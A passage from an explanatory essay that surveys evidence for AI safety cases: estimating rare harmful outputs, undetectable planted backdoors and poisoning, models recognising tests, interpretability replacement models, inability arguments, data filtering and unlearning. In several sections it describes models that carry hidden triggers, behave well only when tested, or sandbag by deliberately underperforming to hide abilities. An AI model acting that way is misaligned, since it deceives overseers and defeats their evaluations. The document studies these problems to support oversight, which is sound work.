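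This works only if the testers can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's internal numbers on ordinary prompts. Their main method splits the numbers from each prompt into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives over 4 billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the rare output. The estimate assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

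They tested these methods on transformers with one, two or four layers, using eight kinds of randomly generated prompt. The rare event was a particular token receiving the highest score. They ran each model about 4 billion times to measure how often this happened for different tokens, and selected tokens with rates between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. With only 65,536 runs, importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by extrapolation and then random testing.

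Wu and Hilton still favour research on extrapolation because the frequency of some failures is easy to estimate even though finding one is practically impossible. Their example is a model that outputs a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of how often each one appears.

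Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching for inputs that produce the rarest outputs often finds none, so the estimated probability is zero. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Their method divides a rare event into more common steps, as a one-in-a-million event might consist of six successive one-in-ten events. It often beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could be better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias. These experiments still used small models and outputs of a single token.

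Jones and colleagues worked with much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful reply instead of recording whether a single reply was harmful. They then used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict P, the probability of a harmful reply to the worst query in a larger set. Under their method, −ln P should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

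For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln P has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

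The researchers generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of forecasting the risk from the worst query, the method's estimate was too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful phrase or keyword, which takes less computation than judging whole replies.

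This is good evidence that a developer can learn more from a small test than just the number of failures. But the forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as queries in actual use, and that the trend among the riskiest queries continues. A hidden trigger that appears in none of the 900 queries would not affect the trend.

### Behaviour that no efficient search can find

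No practical search can find certain planted behaviours. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, such a backdoor is possible for every procedure that trains a classifier. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem) can distinguish the backdoored model from the original by running it on inputs. In their construction, finding even one input on which the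 two models differ is infeasible without the key, including for someone who has the weights. That person might still notice from the weights that a backdoor exists.

A further theorem covers that possibility for random Fourier features, a way of training networks with one hidden layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with the full network and its training data. Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of these problems.

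This second theorem also limits what proofs can do, because it implies that no efficient verifier can certify that honestly trained networks of this kind keep the same answers under alterations as small as the backdoor's. Such a verifier could never certify a backdoored network, since the certificate would be false. It would therefore distinguish the two kinds of network, which the theorem rules out.

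Both theorems require a trainer who plants the backdoor deliberately. They don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the backdoor in the second theorem can survive further training.

Evidence about how a company built its model can help here even though tests can't. The trainer can plant the second theorem's backdoor just by tampering with the random numbers used in training. The bank could supply those numbers and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed procedure with them. This would rule out that backdoor without a search, but it wouldn't show that the agreed procedure produces an aligned model.

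*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only influence the labels on training examples is much weaker. If m labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with m such examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The result is reassuring for someone who has already collected many triggers, perhaps after an attack, but it doesn't help a tester find the first one.

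### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that this is becoming more common. It undermines the 3/n rule because test inputs that a model can recognise are not a random sample of real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a million tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100,000 are evidence of its normal behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests provide no upper bound on its failure rate in normal use.

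Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. For version 2.0 of its automated auditing tool, Petri, Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios and added a classifier to check for realism. It tried both changes on ten models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors, and both reduced how often the models showed awareness of being tested. But the judges worked from transcripts, so they would have missed a model that recognised a test without showing it.

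Wu and Hilton suggest that rare-output estimation might eventually help with models that behave well only in tests. Testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could meet in real use. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without having to imitate real use convincingly. This would require a precise definition of catastrophe and much better estimates than anyone can yet make for large models.

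### When a readable design narrows the search

Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that formal methods are practical only for systems designed to suit them. The same is often true of exhaustive search. If a readable design guarantees that large groups of inputs lead to the same result, one test can cover a whole group, which makes the search much smaller.

The D-RASP program for finding the most frequent character is a good example, since it uses only the share of each character and ignores their order. Three letters can form about 7 × 10²³ strings of 50 characters, but only 1,326 combinations of letter counts are possible. Testing one string for each combination would cover every string, apart from rounding errors. The same 1,326 tests would prove far less about the network the program came from, because nothing guarantees that the network ignores order.

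Reading a program can also expose a backdoor that testing would miss. If a program contains code for recognising a secret trigger, a reader may be unable to work out the trigger but can still ask what the code is for and remove it. This works only if every part of the program has a purpose that someone can check. Some D-RASP programs still contain a small neural network, and some MIPS programs contain numbers with no obvious purpose. Even if the rest of the program is clear, reviewers can't rule out a hidden behaviour in these parts.

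For a chatbot, the difficulty is sorting prompts into groups. A readable rule might require the model to refuse any request for help with growing a pathogen, which leaves only two cases to test. But at present, a neural network that accepts any text would have to decide which case each prompt belongs to. As in Ladner and Althoff's example of the reworded pathogen request, a single synonym can make that network misclassify a prompt. The search for misbehaviour would then have to cover that network, with as many possible prompts as before.

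## How far do these methods reach towards a large language model?

Researchers have proved useful safety properties of networks with about ten thousand parameters (the weights and constants learned in training). Large language models have hundreds of billions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. Most developers of today's leading closed models don't publish the figure.

The table compares GPT-3 with smaller networks. Three rows come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. They give the problems that the programs had to attempt, but did not necessarily solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes these problems.

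| Model | Parameters, or layers | Property | Domain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers that find the largest of four numbers | One layer, one attention head | Proved accuracy of 95.3% on average | All 16.8 million sequences | 2024 |
| Climb-or-descend advice for pilots | About 11,000 | Proved to avoid near-collisions in encounters of any length | Two of eight cases, with the other aircraft flying level | 2024 |
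| Transformer that finds the most frequent character | Four layers, each with four attention heads | Three-line program matches it on at least 90% of sampled inputs | Strings of up to 150 characters | 2026 |
| Quotation circuit in a model of GPT-2's size | Three connections, in a model of about 124 million | Circuit alone proved to choose the right quotation mark | 1,280 prompts | 2026 |
| Competition: ACAS Xu networks | 13,000 each | Ten safety properties (problem set) | Ranges of five measurements | 2025 |
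| Competition: vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same (problem set) | Small photographs whose pixels change by up to 1/255 | 2025 |
| Competition: VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same (problem set) | Images with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 2025 |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 175 billion | None | Any text of up to 2,048 tokens | 2020 |

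GPT-3 has about 16 million times as many parameters as the network that advises pilots. The gap is smaller for VGGNet16, but parameter counts can exaggerate what verifiers can handle. Some competition networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input domain into small pieces far more easily than it could for an image or a prompt. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make them easier to verify. The designers also replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation.

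The competition problem closest to a chatbot concerns two small classifiers, one for medical questions and one for users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. Software based on a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The verifier tries to prove that the classification stays the same throughout a box containing the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so it guarantees nothing about a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

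### Replacement models built from transcoders

In larger models, researchers replace some parts with readable ones and leave the rest unchanged. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for the feed-forward layers of two Anthropic models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a transcoder, a network that reproduces the output of those layers from a long list of features. Only about a hundred features are active at each position in the text, and people can often label a feature by looking at what activates it. If y is a layer's output and ŷ is the transcoder's version, training minimises ‖ŷ − y‖², summed over all layers, plus a penalty that discourages active features.

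The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. The replacement model built with it had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. This leaves out easy predictions, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But the replacement model still uses the original's attention layers, which the transcoder doesn't translate.

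To study a single prompt, researchers calculate the error e = y − ŷ at each layer, where y is the original output and ŷ is the transcoder's. They add e to ŷ and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because even a transcoder that always output zero would match, since e would then equal y.

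The diagrams that people read leave out more, since pruning typically removes nine-tenths of a diagram's parts and a fifth of the behaviour it explains. The diagrams also don't show where the errors come from or why attention selects one word over another. Each feature can contribute to every later layer, so a transcoder might show one step where the original network took several. When Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the original model, the effects generally matched the diagrams, with some deviations.

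### Models trained to be readable

OpenAI's small circuit for closing quotation marks came from a different approach: training a new model to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

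Gao and colleagues used one of these circuits to predict a failure. The circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave out a bracket when the list was long, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar capability. This is good evidence that reading a circuit can reveal faults that a standard test might miss.

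However, Gao and colleagues needed roughly a day of a researcher's work to interpret each of the three circuits by hand, and they already knew which task to look for. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Someone looking for unforeseen misbehaviour has no such examples. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models. This offers some hope of interpreting weight-sparse models without starting from a task.

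Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, training the sparse model alongside it with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers before each attention and feed-forward layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.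 Moving one piece of information across a bridge is also much easier than showing that two models agree on every input.

### Formulas and programs inside ordinary models

In *SymTorch* (2026), Tan, Soubki and Cranmer replaced feed-forward layers with formulas in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. They compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight, then searched for a formula for each of those eight output numbers. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

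Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 0.44, and replacing four raised it by up to 3. At most settings, compression alone did nearly as much damage as compression and formulas together, so better formulas would not have helped much. Tan and colleagues were mainly trying to make the model faster, and they replaced the layers the model could most easily do without. They considered the results competitive only up to seven replaced layers, which leaves 21 feed-forward layers and all the attention layers unchanged.

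Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention instead in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of an attention head's pattern and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text. Generating the programs for four models cost about $150. To score a program, they paired each of the head's attention weights with the program's prediction, then divided the sum of the smaller values in each pair by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the score is (0.6 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.

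Replacing a quarter of the attention heads with programs, starting with the heads whose programs fit best, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. The models answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before with 30% to 40% of heads replaced. But the programs determine only which positions a head attends to, and learned weights still determine what information it copies from them.

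Many of the replaced heads may also do very little. Heads commonly attend almost entirely to the first word, which often has no bearing on the prediction. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best-fitting program was one Claude had written for another head. A good score can therefore mean that a head follows a common pattern, without explaining what the head contributes.

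### Why the remainder matters for alignment

An explanation can be useful even if it covers only 95% of what a model does. A claim of alignment covers all of the model's behaviour, so the other 5% could make the claim false. Even if a replacement matched the original model on 99.9% of prompts, a harmful behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a million could easily fall within the remaining 0.1%, which is a thousand times larger.

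Such a behaviour would barely affect perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The loss on a token is larger the less likely the model considered that token. The 16% rise in perplexity that Hayes and colleagues measured means that the average loss rose by ln 1.16, or about 0.15. If a harmful behaviour affects one token in a million, and a replacement's error raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which is about 15,000 times smaller.

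How researchers choose what to replace makes this worse. They start with parts that fit a simple pattern or have little effect on ordinary text or on a chosen task. A part that acts only when a secret trigger appears would have almost no effect on either, so it would look unimportant.

If the developer leaves the unexplained part running inside a hybrid model, the model can still misbehave. Deleting that part might remove the fault, but it would also remove much of the model's ability, as the 50% match for the 18-layer model suggests. The remaining option is to prove a limit on what the unexplained part can do on any input. Compact proofs do this for one-layer networks, but the limits become uninformative even for a small language model.

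### Will more intelligent models be easier to export?

The remainder would shrink over time if Tegmark is right that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. Failed extractions from today's models would then be weak evidence about future ones. Others expect a large remainder to persist. Huang and colleagues, who decompiled small transformers into D-RASP, think it unlikely that a whole language model reduces to a simple program. They attribute their failures with small models to rules of thumb the models had learned, and a language model has presumably learned far more of these. Gao and colleagues raise a possibility nearly opposite to Tegmark's conjecture, that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

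Somani, who verified the quotation circuit, doesn't expect a single program for the whole model either, because transformers store information in continuous, overlapping patterns. He proposes proving claims about every input in a limited domain, for example that none of them can make a particular circuit activate a forbidden feature. He points out that nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but developers can prove that specific routines in it use memory safely. Such proofs are a realistic goal for a component with a clear job, but they help less with a chatbot, because its users can type things outside any domain the developer chose.

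Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability can reliably find deception. He favours working with real models and judging methods by whether they are useful, even if they give only partial understanding. The errors in replacement models support his doubt, because a reviewer who finds no feature for deception can't tell whether the model has none or the transcoder missed it.

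### What would test the conjecture

Some results seem to support Tegmark. Hayes and colleagues report that the average score of the best program rises with model size, from 69% for GPT-2 to 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. But in their appendix, they give lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%, and describe the fit as generally moderate for the Llama model and closer for GPT-2. Even a clear rise would concern only where attention heads attend, which is a small part of what a model has learned.

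Language models have also become much better at writing verified code, but this doesn't show that the exportable share is growing. Suppose one model can do 100 tasks and export 60 of them as programs, while a stronger model can do 1,000 and export 300. The stronger model exports five times as many tasks, but its exportable share is only 30%, compared with 60% for the weaker model.

A proper test would need a limit on the length of the programs. Without one, any network's abilities could be exported in full, because an exact translation of its arithmetic counts as a program. Researchers could take a series of increasingly capable models, draw a random sample of the tasks that each one does well, and apply the same extraction method with the same budget to each. The programs would have to contain no neural network and be tested on new inputs, including unusual ones. The conjecture predicts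 that the share of tasks on which the programs match their models will rise with capability. If that share stayed level or fell across several generations of models, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture.

The choice of tasks would matter a great deal. People already know short programs for sorting and arithmetic, so success on those tasks would reveal little about the rest of a model's knowledge. Judging whether advice is harmful would be a much better test, because language models can often do it and nobody knows how to write a program that does.

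## How does the claim differ from showing that a model cannot cause harm?

A claim that a model cannot cause a certain harm concerns its abilities, while a claim of alignment concerns what it does with them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, which is an inability argument. It is also safe if the robber is an adult who never steals, which is closer to what alignment by construction would establish.

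When nobody can understand a model's internal workings, it is usually much easier to argue that the model cannot cause harm than that it is aligned by construction. The developer needs a list of unacceptable outcomes and evidence that the model can't bring them about, but doesn't have to explain how the network works or define good behaviour.

### The argument step by step

Clymer and colleagues set out the argument in six steps:

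1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the part of an attacker, lists ways that users or the model itself could cause the unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks. These are safe to run, and a model that can't do them shouldn't be able to carry out the harmful strategies either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer fine-tunes it on demonstrations of people doing them.
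4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing the tasks while it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with real attackers and with the model.

For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for complete instructions for making a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test whether such instructions work, so the proxy task might be to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about weapon development.

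Developers can observe whether a model fails a task, but it is harder to show that fine-tuning would have revealed a hidden ability. The model might be able to do the task in a way that none of the demonstrations used, or the demonstrations might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training to hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues say that it is not well understood when fine-tuning works as a test.

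The fifth step is difficult because people can make a model more capable without its developer's help. Prompting models to reason step by step, for instance, made them substantially more capable. If the weights are public, anyone can also train the model further. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each task. If a model fails even the easier versions, a slightly better prompt is unlikely to make it dangerous.

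They rate arguments that a model cannot cause harm as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working for very capable models. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

### A worked case: cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks that claim down until each part is specific enough to test.

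For known types of attack, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker has some technical skill but isn't an expert, and wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the solver can discover weaknesses, and the other whether the solver can exploit them. To choose a pass mark, the developer needs to know how well people at each level do with only an internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. The claim holds if non-experts solve 20% with the model's help, but fails if they solve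 45%. The developer may also need to test the model working as an agent, because an attacker could build an agent more capable than a person using a chatbot.

Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail even if the model scores badly:

- Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does poorly.
- Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete.
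- A hostile state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities, and could use it to fine-tune the model more effectively than the evaluators did.

Nobody can design proxy tasks for new types of attack, because nobody knows what to test. The template relies instead on watching for such attacks and taking the model offline if they appear. That response may be too slow, and it can't work once people have downloaded the weights.

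The template also lets developers focus on the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. But language models can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, so the developer would need evidence that the attacks rank similarly in difficulty for the model.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging less important when the concern is misuse by people, and very unlikely in the models of 2024. An inability argument is meant to avoid relying on the model's motives, but it would partly depend on them if sandbagging became likely.

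### The two claims compared

| | Aligned by construction | Unable to cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer assert? | The model meets its specification, and the way the developer built it is the reason | The model can't bring about a listed harm, even if it or its user tries |
| What refutes the claim? | An input in the domain on which the model breaks its specification | A demonstration that the model can do it, with any prompt, tools or fine-tuning that a real attacker could use |
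| Does it survive a more capable model? | Possibly, but the new model needs its own proof | Only until a new model gains the ability, and each one needs new tests |
| Does it survive fine-tuning by others? | No, because the proof doesn't cover the changed weights | Only if the evidence covers that kind and amount of fine-tuning |
| Does it need a specification of good behaviour? | Yes | No, but it needs a list of unacceptable outcomes |

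An inability claim leaves open what the model would do if it could. A model that would help attack a power grid, but lacks the skill, passes all six steps. If its developer then trains a more skilful model in the same way, the earlier result is no reason to expect the new model to refuse. The claim also covers only the listed harms, so a model that can't attack a power grid might still lie to its users.

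### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also build a model so that it lacks a dangerous ability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that training a finished model to refuse harmful requests often leaves the underlying ability in place, and an attacker may be able to recover it. An attacker has less to recover from a model that never learned the relevant facts.

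O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. A program first searched each document for listed words such as "pathogen", and over 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking. A small neural network could then select which of the remaining documents to remove. This two-stage filter took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

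O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, then tested them on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. The original multiple-choice test was a poor proxy, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They removed the items that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested each possible answer separately so that a model couldn't compare the options. On this harder test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

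They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cheaply continue for longer, but they think finding good data would be a bigger obstacle, since making the harmless test material cost over $200,000.

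The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They did well on questions they were meant to be unable to answer when they were given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the forbidden subject, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards held up when fine-tuning was combined with an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for the information themselves may gain little from a model that searches for them. This is less reassuring if the concern is a model acting on its own, because it could run the search too.

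### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous sentence can discard useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model after using 1/7,000 as much computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

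The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is promising for larger models. But the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that a very large filtered model would stay below a danger threshold, so the developer still has to test the finished model.

### Removing an ability, then distilling

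Filtering requires developers to identify dangerous text before training. Unlearning methods try to suppress an ability in a finished model, for example by training it to spread its predictions evenly on text about the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning usually restores the ability quickly.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. Its weights had kept much of the ability even though its outputs no longer showed it, so comparing the two models' outputs before fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

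A third network started from random weights and learned from the same English-only outputs. It was about as slow to learn Korean as the model it copied. Lee and colleagues therefore propose suppressing the ability and then distilling the resulting model into a new network. The new network learns from outputs that don't display the ability, and it doesn't start with the weights in which the ability was hidden.

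Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. If θ stands for the weights after unlearning and N for random weights, the student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α controls how much of the old network to erase and β controls the amount of noise. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more computation to repair the network. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

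These results are for small models and simple abilities. In an experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, and questions related to biological and cyber weapons, the method again slowed relearning, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop partly to distilling on very little data. Because the student starts from a damaged copy of its teacher, it may also inherit other traits more easily, as students did in the experiments on subliminal learning.

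### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A third approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to parts that the developer can remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general way to do this. The method blocks some weight adjustments during training, depending on the type of data, so that each type mainly changes a chosen part of the network.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 254 million parameters, which they trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and treated three groups of articles differently:

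- Articles labelled as biology could adjust only the reserved parts.
- Some of the other articles ran through the network with the reserved parts switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles, which might contain some biology, trained the network normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Restoring the lost knowledge of biology then took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained with strict filtering, compared with 13 million for a standard unlearning method. Training this way took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

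The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, but the model that remained had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. Once the reserved parts had begun to specialise in Spanish, they also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text.

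Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language to a model with 800 million parameters. The output of each layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the shared core and the other Eᵢ are the modules. The switch m₁ is always 1, and the developer sets each of the others to 1 to include a module or 0 to remove it. A hospital could therefore use a version with virology while the public uses one without it, and the developer needs only one training run for both.

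Removing a module is easy to verify, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In this experiment, training on text about the four subjects also updated the shared core about half of the time, so some of the knowledge could have ended up there. Tests suggest that this didn't matter much, because the model without the relevant module resisted fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. But Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens for each attack, and they say that an attacker with much more data should expect to recover some of the knowledge. The method matched filtering closely in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

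### Why missing knowledge is not alignment

All these methods target what a model knows or can do. They are similar in form to alignment by construction because they give a developer a reason, beyond test results, to expect that the model can't do something. But none of them determines how the model will use the abilities it still has.

O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into harmful replies, even after safety training. They suggest that filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of the sources. A tendency to insult people, or to go along with a harmful request, doesn't require precise facts and could arise from many kinds of text. This hypothesis fits the evidence so far.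 If it is right, filtering might keep a model from learning how to grow a pathogen without reducing its tendency to go along with a request for help growing one.

Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Removing knowledge can therefore make some training for good behaviour easier, but Rathi and Radford still had to do that training separately.

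When the developer of a modular model switches the virology module back on for a trusted laboratory, the inability argument no longer applies to that version. The developer then has to argue that the laboratory will use the model responsibly, that safeguards will prevent misuse, or that it will behave well.

### Where inability arguments stand now

Developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable of causing each kind of serious harm. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. This rules out an inability argument like that of Goemans and colleagues, so the case for deploying the model has to rest on safeguards, restricted access or the model's own behaviour.

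Inability arguments have lasted longer for some biological and chemical risks. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, Anthropic still held that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This claim is limited, because a model below that threshold might still help someone make a known weapon.

Filtering training data may also keep a model unable to cause harm for longer in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses and keep most of what users want from a chatbot. But finding weaknesses in software requires much of the same skill as writing and repairing it, and that skill is one of the main things customers pay for.

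## How does each kind of evidence fit into a safety case?

Each kind of evidence supports particular claims in a safety case, and the developer has to explain why those claims together make the system safe enough. An equivalence check, for instance, can show that a distilled model reproduces the original network, but it is no evidence that the specification is right. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

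- *Objectives* define "safe enough". One example is that a model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- *Arguments* break the objectives down into claims, and those into narrower claims, until evidence can support each one directly.
- *Evidence* includes test results, verification results and expert opinion, with an explanation of how the developer obtained them.
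- *Scope* identifies the system and the setting in which the argument holds. It can also set an expiry point, such as a stated amount of further training, after which the developer needs a new case.

The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four main types of argument. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause harm, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy and so wouldn't cause harm even though it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Claiming that a model is aligned by construction is a way of arguing that it is trustworthy.

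### A claim inside the case

Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes. Showing that a design follows a standard or that the developer used the best available tests isn't enough. "We built this model from parts that people have read and checked" also describes the product and the process, so the developer still has to connect it to an outcome.

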